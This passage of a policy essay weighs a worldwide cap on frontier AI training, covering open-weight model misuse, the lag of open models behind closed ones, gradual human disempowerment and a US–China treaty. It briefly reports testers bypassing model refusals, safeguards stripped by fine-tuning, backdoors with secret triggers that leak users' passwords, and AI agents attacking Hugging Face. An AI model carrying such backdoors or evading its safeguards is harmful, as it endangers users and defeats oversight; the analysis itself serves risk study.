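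Supporters of a hardwired pause suggest something smaller that could run from the beginning. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday propose "internationally governed scientific preserves", which are sites for declared research on training-capable chips. Unlike MAGIC, which would be closed, a preserve would work in the open and do research with no mandate to build the next frontier model.

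The op-ed does not give a preserve's size, which would largely determine how dangerous it was. Researchers at a preserve with a few hundred chips could test whether a new training method makes small models more honest, but they could not show that the method works on frontier models. A preserve with 100,000 chips would make that possible, but it would effectively be a joint project and would also need voting rules, kill switches and a way to stop its host from taking it over.

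## Misuse of models that have already been released

A halt on frontier training and a joint project both control which models people build next, but neither removes the models that already exist, and someone who wants to misuse AI may not need a newer one. Barnett and Scher rated the misuse risk "low" under a halt, partly because they assumed powerful models would not have spread too far by then. Whether that rating holds depends on what the published models can already do and how much people could improve them without breaking the limits on training.

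### Running a finished model

As Barnett points out, a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can run one of the largest open models, which takes up about a terabyte. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. People could therefore legally run the most capable open models without inspectors seeing what they used them for.

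A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, block users, fix weak safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anyone who downloads the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers easily got past the refusals.

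Users can also weaken safeguards without meaning to. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and Nvidia warn that adapting, merging or compressing a model can damage its safeguards without reducing its performance.

### How far open models trail

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

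AISI tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, the model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had it attack simulated company networks from start to finish. One of these attacks has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. Nobody was defending these networks, so the model would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

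The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model, comparing its overall ability with that of GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and its hacking ability with that of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent figure, from October 2026, for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | Published | What the tests covered | Months behind closed models |
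|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Nearly 7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so on its tests open models were catching up. Epoch AI's October figure is larger than AISI's for short tasks, but the two groups used different tests, so the difference doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

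### When the halt begins

These lags determine how late governments could act. Suppose companies build a closed model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, and open models would normally match it several months later. A halt that lets companies keep publishing models they have already trained must begin before that closed model exists. If the halt also bans publication, governments have a few more months.

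| Start of the halt | If companies may still publish | If governments ban publication |
|---|---|---|
| Before any closed model is dangerous | No dangerous model exists | No dangerous model exists |
| Within about 4–7 months afterwards | Dangerous weights could become public | A few companies hold dangerous weights |
| Later | Dangerous weights are probably public | Dangerous weights are probably public |

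A strict training cap would make it harder for open developers to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that the recent open models Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is several times the draft treaty's cap, so their developers could not legally train larger successors. Most of the remaining gap between open and closed models would close only if companies published models they had trained before the halt. The leading company would have little reason to do this, because it would have no better model to sell instead, but a company in third place might do it to win users.

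The ban on publication would help most just after a large jump in ability. AISI recorded some of its biggest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models kept trailing by 4 to 7 months, they would match those two between August and November 2026. AISI warns that past lags do not predict whether open developers can repeat these jumps. Still, a ban that began in 2027 could well come too late to contain abilities that only two companies had in April 2026.

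### Whether existing models are safe to keep running

Barnett's plan would let people keep running existing systems because he judges that they are not catastrophically dangerous. The evidence from 2026 supports that judgment better for published models than for the strongest closed ones.

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. It began offering Astra to customers two days later, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities. OpenAI therefore considers Astra safe enough to run under its own control, but this does not imply that a copy without those controls would be safe. Critical is also OpenAI's own category, and a model could reach it without being able to cause a civilisational disaster.

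Anthropic reported mixed findings on chemical and biological weapons in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping people make novel weapons.

The best direct evidence about beginners is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks and let one group use AI models while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the other group, or four people and five if the groups were about equal in size. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI access doing anything from greatly reducing the success rate to almost tripling it.

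The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. It also tested beginners, while Anthropic was concerned about groups that already have money and skills. A person who fails at laboratory work may still be dangerous as part of a team that can do it.

An older test by OpenAI is also out of date. Before publishing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, the company trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this copy still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its High level for biological risk. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss scored 141 and o3 scored 147, but the open model Kimi K2.6 reached 152 in April 2026. General ability isn't the same as skill in biology, but a comparison with o3 no longer gives much reassurance about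 the best open models.

Criminals already use published models. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. No attack of this kind has come close to a catastrophe. So the premise behind the draft treaty looks defensible for the models that people could download in late 2026, although the evidence on biology is limited. For Astra and Mythos 5, the premise depends on the companies keeping control of the weights.

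### What a fixed ceiling gives defenders

A halt would still greatly reduce the risk of misuse if AI abilities would otherwise keep growing. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models. Defenders currently have a few months before each new level of ability spreads, but under a halt they could work against roughly the same level for years.

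In the table, the assumed chance of a catastrophe from misuse starts at 0.5% a year. The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rate.

| What happens over five years | Chance of a catastrophe from misuse |
|---|---|
| No halt, and the yearly risk doubles each year | 15% |
| Halt, and the yearly risk stays the same | 2.5% |
| Halt, and better defences halve the yearly risk each year | 1% |
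| Halt, but better use of old models raises the yearly risk by 30% each year | 4.4% |

On these numbers, even the worst halt removes more than two-thirds of the risk. The reduction is smaller if misuse would have grown slowly without a halt, or if the models already in circulation are more dangerous than people think.

How much defenders gain also depends on how quickly they can act. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If attackers' capabilities stop improving, a software company has time to find the weaknesses in its products, but its customers remain exposed until they install the fixes. Biological defences such as new vaccines take much longer to develop, so a long halt might help more there.

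### How old models could become more dangerous

The last row of the table reflects the possibility that people will get more out of models they already have. Only two months after GLM-5.2, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which became the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that it used the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training".

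GLM-5.3 shows that a published model may have a lot of unused potential. Z.ai had far more computing power than a small criminal group would, so its results don't indicate what such a group could achieve with sixteen chips. The draft treaty's limit on post-training would be hard to enforce on clusters that nobody monitors.

Some changes to a released model need very little computing. Help Net Security describes how the security firm ProjectDiscovery used one rented chip to hide a backdoor in a small Alibaba model, so that a secret trigger made it give away its user's passwords and keys. In another experiment, researchers planted a backdoor by altering about 0.02% of a model's weights. These attacks harm people who download a tampered copy, and a training cap would not prevent them.

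A programmer can also make a model more useful without changing its weights, by giving it search engines, other software and ways to check its own work, or by letting it run for longer. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated what open models can do, because the testers did not try to get the most out of each one. Open models are also cheap to run. An attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the comparable closed models.

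Theft might become a larger problem under a halt than it is now. In a race, a stolen model loses much of its value within a year because better ones replace it. During a halt, it would remain among the best in the world, so thieves would benefit from it for longer, and they would also have more time to steal one. If the chance that somebody stole a leading model were 5% a year, it would be about 40% over ten years. Governments would therefore have to protect closed models for as long as the halt lasted, even if their owners were no longer earning much from them.

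### Limits on publication

An agreement to prevent misuse would have to restrict the release of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Several Chinese companies began restricting releases voluntarily in 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards before publishing them. Alibaba kept the weights of its newest Qwen model private. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of their latest models before release.

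DeepSeek went further in December 2026 with a written policy on which future models people may download. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the company assesses each model for hacking, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It may withhold the weights if it cannot show a safety margin against severe risks. Approval to offer a model online does not cover publishing its weights. DeepSeek also plans to test models with its online filters switched off, because a downloaded model would run without them.

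That is a sensible test for any international rule to copy, but the developer decides whether its own model passes, and competitors may decide differently. A training cap can survive a few small violations, but one company anywhere can defeat a ban on releasing a particular model by publishing it once. China's commerce ministry has proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, and might restrict the use of "world-leading" models abroad. In the United States, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of their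 models once they publish them.

Companies could instead remove dangerous knowledge before publishing a model. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive hacking material out of the training data is a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though not perfect. GLM-5.3's rapid gains suggest that someone with enough computing power might be able to restore some of the model's hacking ability.

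Limits on publishing models can also make it harder to defend against attacks. Fortune (2026) reported that when AI agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 records of the intrusion. American models had been less useful because of their safeguards. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. The risk researcher Papadatos replied in The Next Web that this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

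Papadatos's point is strong for organisations that update slowly, though Hugging Face shows that some defenders benefit. AISI adds that open models let people keep data private, adapt a model to their own work and do safety research that requires access to the weights. Withholding models would also concentrate more power in the companies that own them. A rule that covered only models with dangerous hacking or biological abilities would avoid some of these drawbacks, but governments would have to test each model before its release.

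### Controls on use, and deletion

Banning publication cannot help with a model that is already public. If that model turned out to be dangerous, governments would have to control inference on small clusters as well as large ones. Barnett thinks this might be prohibitively difficult.

Simple arithmetic supports his pessimism. If governments lost track of one in a thousand of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts, the missing 20,000 could run about 1,500 copies of a model that needs thirteen chips per copy. The same chips would be of little use for frontier training with today's methods if they were scattered in small groups. Governments could tolerate that many missing chips under a training cap, but not if they were trying to prevent every use of a dangerous model.

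The problem would get harder as small models improved. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier models' performance within a year. A halt would slow this, but developers could still train small models within the limits. If models with dangerous abilities could run on home computers, governments would have to monitor what people did on them, which MIRI's treaty drafters consider wrong as well as impractical. Chips that could run only approved models and not train new ones would be less intrusive, but people could run any model on the old chips until governments had collected them.

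Deleting a model's weights could help only while a few organisations held them, and even then a rival government could not verify the deletion. Barnett explains that ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Tamper-proof logs would not prove that no copies remained, because someone might extract the weights through physical signals from the hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for an outside thief. If the developer had shared the model with a small group, police might stop further copying but could hardly prove that none had occurred.

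Barnett therefore wants governments to watch for attempts to remove the weights from any company that has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, in addition to monitoring inference. Even this could fail if someone had copied the model before the surveillance began.

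## Gradual disempowerment under a cap on training

In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose their influence as companies and governments use AI legally for ordinary purposes. A cap on training would leave nearly all of this use unrestricted. Governments can fight misuse by stopping people who want to do harm, but that does not help with gradual disempowerment.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

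Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the question of why economies, cultures and states serve people at all. Kulveit's short answer, in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, is that people are extremely useful to these systems. The full argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
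2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI can pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes the others worse.
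6. If they all drift in the same direction, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to feed and protect themselves.

People influence what companies make by spending their wages. If AI does most of the work, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A company that kept its human staff out of loyalty would lose business to cheaper rivals, so competition pushes each company to hand more work to AI.

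Culture has always spread through human minds, so an idea that ruins the people who hold it can spread only so far. AI can write stories, recommend them and keep people company, so how far an idea spreads could depend less on whether it is good for anyone.

States need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and rulers who treat them badly enough risk strikes, mutiny or revolt. A government has less to fear if AI companies pay most of the taxes and AI runs the offices and the police.

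People often use one social system to correct another, as when voters get the state to regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to become harder. Companies that profit from AI would have more money for lobbying, and a government that depended on their taxes would be reluctant to restrain them. AI-made media could persuade voters that handing more decisions to AI was sensible. These changes don't require a sudden leap in what AI can do.

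In an interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compared the process to what happened to the English aristocracy. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He also mentioned kings who became figureheads. That example is weaker because Charles I lost a civil war and an invading army drove out James II, so neither lost power unnoticed.

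### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a related argument about financial incentives. States that live mainly on income from a natural resource such as oil gain little financially from educating their citizens or helping them find work, and many of them neglect their people. Drago and Laine think governments and companies living on income from AI would have the same incentive to neglect people.

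The evidence from oil is mixed, as they acknowledge. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources, a little over $8,000, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and its national fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen.

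Resource income therefore doesn't determine how a state treats its people. Drago and Laine conclude from the successes that states should build strong democratic institutions before the money arrives and keep people central to the economy. They doubt that autocracies would follow Oman, where the threat of revolt made the rulers generous. A state with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would have much less reason to fear a revolt.

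People who warn of an intelligence curse expect it to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out and people have to extract it, while AI would keep improving until it replaced people in the economy, the army and the bureaucracy. A cap on training is meant to stop that improvement, so it would directly address this part of the argument.

The same is true of what they call pyramid replacement. First, companies hire fewer beginners because AI agents can do entry-level work. Junior jobs then disappear, followed by middle management and senior staff, until a few companies have no human employees. In their account, each later stage begins when developers release better AI. If nobody released better AI, the process would stop at whatever stage it had reached.

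### What stops when training stops

A cap would affect the parts of the mechanism differently.

| Part of the mechanism | Under a worldwide training cap |
|---|---|
| AI takes over work that no existing model can do | Mostly stops |
| Companies adopt existing models | Continues |
| Companies reorganise around those models | Continues, perhaps faster |
| People lose skills they no longer practise | Continues |
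| AI makes more of what people read and watch | Continues |
| Governments need fewer officials, soldiers and taxpayers | Slows |
| Companies and states compete to use more AI | Continues |

The first row includes the word "mostly" because MIRI's draft treaty would allow some new training, such as for self-driving vehicles. A narrow driving system could replace millions of drivers without being useful for building superintelligence. Companies would also keep getting more out of existing models.

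The inference-only chips of a hardwired pause would probably also make AI labour much cheaper. Some work that AI can already do, but at too high a price, would then be worth automating.

Reorganisation might speed up because the tools would stop changing. A company that redesigns its offices around a model in 2026 risks having to do it again in 2027. If it expected the same model to be among the best for ten years, the investment would be safer.

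Loss of skill could make the change hard to undo. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper by Sahoo in which people delegate to AI because it is more efficient than they are, lose the capacity to do the work themselves, and find it increasingly hard to resist further delegation. This could happen with a fixed set of models if people used them for long enough. This dependence would also make it harder to switch AI off later, which is why Barnett counts it among the obstacles to restraint.

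### How far existing models could still spread

Suppose that 22% of firms use AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. If the share kept growing by six percentage points a year, it would reach 52% after five years and 82% after ten. If it instead followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it would reach about 65% after five years and 92% after ten. Most of AI's spread among firms could therefore happen during a ten-year pause.

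The US Census Bureau's business survey counts the firms that use AI, so a shop owner who uses a chatbot to write adverts counts as much as a bank that has automated a department. The count gives very little information about how much work AI has taken over in those firms.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (November 2025), 23% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, and another 39% said it was experimenting with them. Only 39% reported that AI had any effect on operating profit. Perhaps the agents aren't very useful, or perhaps companies have not yet reorganised to benefit from them. If companies have yet to reorganise, a cap on training would leave much more room for change. The survey data don't show which explanation is right, and they rely on what managers report to a consultancy that sells advice about AI.

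*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 13% relative decline in the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. This looks like the first stage of pyramid replacement. Economists dispute the cause, however, because employers of exposed young workers, such as software companies, also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Employment of more experienced workers in the same jobs was stable or growing.

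A cap that employers expected to last might help these workers. A company that thinks AI will do senior work in five years has little reason to train juniors. If it thought AI would stay at its present level until the late 2030s, it would need experienced staff and have to train them. A pause of a few months wouldn't change its decision.

Under a cap, the limit is the amount of work existing models could do if every firm used them fully. These surveys do not measure that amount. The next table combines three guesses about the limit with the S-shaped curve. It overstates the change for each guess because it assumes that every firm using AI hands over all the work the models can do.

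| Share of all work that existing models could do | Handed over after 5 years | Handed over after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 18% |
| 40% | 26% | 37% |
| 60% | 39% | 55% |

The cap's start date largely determines which row is closest to the truth. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about as far as its tests can measure. Drago and Laine wrote in April 2025 that one or two more leaps in performance could make technology companies largely automatable. Some of those leaps may already have happened, although success at software tasks is weak evidence of ability in nursing, teaching or negotiation.

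### Is a cap enough?

The best argument that a cap is enough relies on the third step in Kulveit and colleagues' list, that people lose influence because the systems stop needing them. If existing models could do 40% of all work, companies and governments would still need people for the rest, and those people could still strike, quit, vote and pay taxes. Many would have to change jobs and some would lose out badly, but that has happened in earlier waves of automation without people in general losing control.

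A cap on training can prevent gradual disempowerment if people keep most of their influence until they become nearly unnecessary. If their influence instead falls in proportion to the work that AI does, they would still lose a substantial share of it under a cap. Nobody has good evidence on which is closer to the truth.

Average figures could also mislead, because some jobs matter much more to political power than others. A government needs only a small part of the workforce to watch its opponents and put down protests. If existing models could do most of that work, people would lose an important check on their rulers while most citizens still had jobs.

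Barnett and Scher did not rate gradual disempowerment separately, but they list "slow societal disruption" among the advantages of a halt. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that a halt would end the risk. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model would not cover one that replaced a third of office workers and did nothing else, so his regime would give regulators no reason to restrict it.

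*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford basic necessities. Much of the risk management in that scenario has to happen after the models exist, by managing how society adopts them and making sure people's needs are met. A cap on training wouldn't do either of these things, but it could give governments more time to do them.

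### Doubts about the argument itself

Some critics think gradual disempowerment is too unlikely to deserve this much attention. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that it is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI might even be good, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It also asks why society couldn't deal with the problems as they appeared.

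In the forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter argued that power would end up with some group of people. Companies run by AI would still pay their shareholders, so shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians would get rich and decide how to spend the money. The commenter wanted a story, plausible at every step, that ended with AIs in power pursuing values no human endorsed. Another commenter thought gradual disempowerment was implausible if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its designers intended.

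One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the first critic's assumptions failing completely, and expected the trouble to start with legal rights for AI systems. The author accepted that the paper had not explained well enough how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover. Another reply, in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is that people with perfectly loyal AI representatives might still fail to cooperate. For example, if local governments in an arms race each had their own AGI diplomats, the diplomats might end the race, or they might try to outmanoeuvre one another with threats and binding commitments until no settlement was possible. The writer was not certain which would happen, and thought it depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

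The critics' request for a concrete story seems fair, and the replies don't fully meet it. But if the likely result is instead that a few shareholders or officials control everyone else, as the critics suggest, then the danger is power concentration rather than gradual disempowerment. A cap on training doesn't remove that danger either.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes things worse. These accounts describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, but Jedlička argues that people facing that prospect would organise, protest and vote. Public beliefs can have large effects before the technology does, as when customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the worst disruption might come from people's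 reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI.

If that is right, a cap would give unions, voters and legislators more years to respond to each change. But it would also reduce the fear that makes people organise, because the most alarming systems would no longer be on the way. A slow loss of influence under a successful treaty might therefore meet less resistance than a fast loss without one.

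*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the first step of the argument, that today's systems serve people fairly well. The framework depends on those systems being good enough for people to correct mistakes, and if they aren't, policies based on it may not work. This is more an objection to the remedies than a reason to worry less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts the danger and knows of no good proposal for dealing with it.

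### Competition that a training cap does not reach

Under a cap on training, inspectors would look for hidden chips and forbidden training. A company that replaced its accountants with an approved model would break no rule, so even perfect inspectors would have nothing to report.

Companies also have less reason to restrain themselves than states in a race to superintelligence do. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, rushing is dangerous for the country that rushes, whereas most of the harm from ordinary automation falls on others. Suppose there are 100 companies, and each can save 10 units of money by replacing its staff. When one company does this, its former workers spend less, which costs each of the 100 companies 0.2 units. The company gains 9.8 whatever the others do, but if all 100 do the same, each saves 10 and loses 20.

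Only an outside rule can change that result, but within one country that rule can be national. A government can tax AI revenue, pay everyone an income, or require companies to keep people in certain roles. However, Drago and Laine expect a state that taxed AI to fund a basic income to fall behind those that didn't, because the others would put the money into better models and into companies that use them.

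A training cap would ease that pressure, which is probably the most useful thing it would do against gradual disempowerment. If nobody may build a better frontier model, a country gives up less by spending its AI revenue on its citizens. But it would still have higher costs than its neighbours, and companies could move elsewhere.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI revenue, which could support people and subsidise human work. They think these measures need international coordination, since any country that adopted them alone would be at a disadvantage. They also think most of the measures would only delay disempowerment.

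Rules requiring human oversight of AI would be hard to check across borders. A company could comply by employing one person to approve everything its AI proposed, and a foreign inspector would struggle to show that this person wasn't really reviewing the proposals. Taxes are easier to verify because laws and budgets are public. The chip register needed for a training cap could also help, because a government that knew where all large clusters were could tax their use.

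Political rights may matter most and be the hardest to put into a treaty. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse. An agreement that guaranteed citizens a vote whatever their economic value would require the Chinese government to give up its monopoly on power, and making that a condition could mean losing China, one of the two members the cap can't do without. Drago and Laine also prefer to avoid centralised control over AI. They want technology that defends against AI catastrophes, partly to weaken the case for such control, and AI that many people own and that makes workers more productive.

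States have some experience of limiting economic competition by agreement. The International Labour Organization's constitution of 1919 warns that a country with inhumane working conditions is an obstacle to others that want to improve theirs. The organisation's first convention limited industrial work to eight hours a day, but the United States never ratified it. The organisation can investigate and criticise violators but has rarely done more.

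Trade agreements can have more force. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 lets the American government withdraw tariff benefits from a single Mexican factory that denies its workers the right to organise. Rules on AI deployment could similarly penalise companies by restricting their access to a market, though this would only affect companies that export.

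The closest precedent for taxing AI is the global minimum tax. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate, so that governments would stop undercutting one another's rates. The United States later obtained an exemption from the main provisions for companies based there. Many of the companies that earn the most from AI are American, so an AI tax with a similar exemption would miss much of the revenue.

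## A US–China agreement and who else would have to join

Taxes and rules on how companies use AI need the support of most trading countries, because work and profits can move across borders. A cap on frontier training could begin with far fewer, since few countries have the companies, chips and staff to train a frontier model. The cap would need both the United States and China. It is less clear how long an agreement between only those two would last, and which other countries they would need.

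### How much time each group would buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These 2025 estimates are for reaching the present frontier, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to reach superintelligence.

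Six months still fits the evidence, since government testers put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. Catching up could take longer if American companies stopped, because followers learn partly from the leader. In Gan's example, the time doubles to 12 months.

The blog post *America First* goes further, suggesting that if Chinese companies progress mainly by training on the outputs of public American models, an American slowdown might slow everyone even without a treaty. The author calls this speculation. Copying can help a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it, so the idea depends on whether Chinese companies could then advance on their own. They probably could. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as incredibly inventive despite having far less computing power, and *America First* concedes that American laboratories now rely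 on several techniques that Chinese ones pioneered.

A halt by one country could still be a first step. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States might halt domestically and use its lead to negotiate, since accepting the losses from a halt would show that it took the danger seriously. But six months is a short time to agree on a treaty and build the means to verify compliance.

The estimate of a couple of years for a US–China halt is harder to test. The United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. Together they released 73 leading models in 2024, while all other countries combined released 13. A June 2026 podcast episode hosted by Tom Reed put the cost of a frontier project by allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years. Its guest thought the project probably wouldn't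 happen, because governments would have to borrow for a venture with no business case.

Catching up would be much cheaper once the frontier stopped moving. A site with 100,000 H100s could match Grok 4's estimated training compute in two months, and at $30,000 each the chips would cost $3 billion. Buildings and power would add to this, and training an equivalent of a 2026 model would cost more, but many governments could afford it. A halt would also leave thousands of frontier researchers without their usual work, and some might accept offers abroad. It therefore seems plausible that a halt would last a couple of years if outsiders can buy chips and hire these people. It could last much longer if they can't.

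### The countries that supply the chips

Five other countries could do the most to keep chips from anyone outside the agreement. Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC, and the Netherlands has ASML, which makes chip-printing machines. South Korea has two of the three firms that make memory for AI chips. Germany makes the mirrors inside ASML's machines, and Japan supplies most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chip factories use.

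The United States can already put pressure on them. Its export rules cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, as Brookings notes. If the United States and China both asked the five to stop selling to outsiders, refusing would mean defying the world's two largest economies.

The suppliers would still have reasons to object. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that holding a supply-chain chokepoint is most valuable when AI advances fast and the best models are far ahead of cheap ones. A halt would end those conditions, so the suppliers would lose bargaining power as well as sales. Under MIRI's draft treaty, two foreign governments could also limit how many chips the suppliers' factories made. Scher and colleagues expect the Executive Council may eventually admit states with particular leverage over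 AI development, which would give suppliers a say but also add vetoes.

China claims Taiwan as its territory and would probably refuse to treat it as an equal party. The agreement could work without Taiwan's signature if Taiwanese law required TSMC to report its output and sell only to registered data centres.

### Who must sign, who must not help and whom to deter

The minimum number of participants depends on what counts as participating. The United States and China would have to accept limits on their own companies. Suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines would only have to keep those products away from anyone who refuses the limits.

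| Countries | What the agreement needs from them | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Stop frontier training and admit inspectors | There is no strong coordination |
| Taiwan and South Korea | Report output and sell only to registered sites | Outsiders can buy chips at once |
| Netherlands, Germany and Japan | Withhold machines and materials from outsiders | Outsiders can build chip factories over several years |
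| Countries with large data centres | Register chips and admit inspectors | Companies can move their training there |
| States willing to defy the agreement | Nothing, if they can't get enough chips | Members turn to sanctions and perhaps sabotage |

Companies could exploit the situation in the fourth row without any government intending to break the rules. Barnett and Scher point out that many American AI companies use foreign subsidiaries and contractors to avoid taxes and regulations, and they ask whether this would make a shutdown harder. But some possible hosts seem willing to cooperate. The United Arab Emirates joined 19 other countries and the EU in calling for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

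The last row is the most dangerous if it includes a nuclear power such as Russia. Members could threaten a small state's data centres, but few would risk nuclear war to stop a training run. Denying such a country chips would be safer, and would work best if members started before it had a large stock.

The group would also have to grow. If the compute needed to repeat a training run fell threefold each year, a run that first took 100,000 chips would take about 400 after five years. Those chips would cost around $12 million, which dozens of countries and many companies could afford. Two signatories and five suppliers might be enough at the start, but a halt lasting a decade would need nearly every country, or an effective ban on research.

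### Middle powers and access to their markets

Countries that make no chips can threaten not to buy AI products. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible partners. These countries would open their combined markets only to companies that tested their models before release and accepted independent audits.

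This might improve the models that companies sell abroad. It would have less effect on a model that a company uses only internally, for example to design a successor, because the company wouldn't need foreign customers for it.

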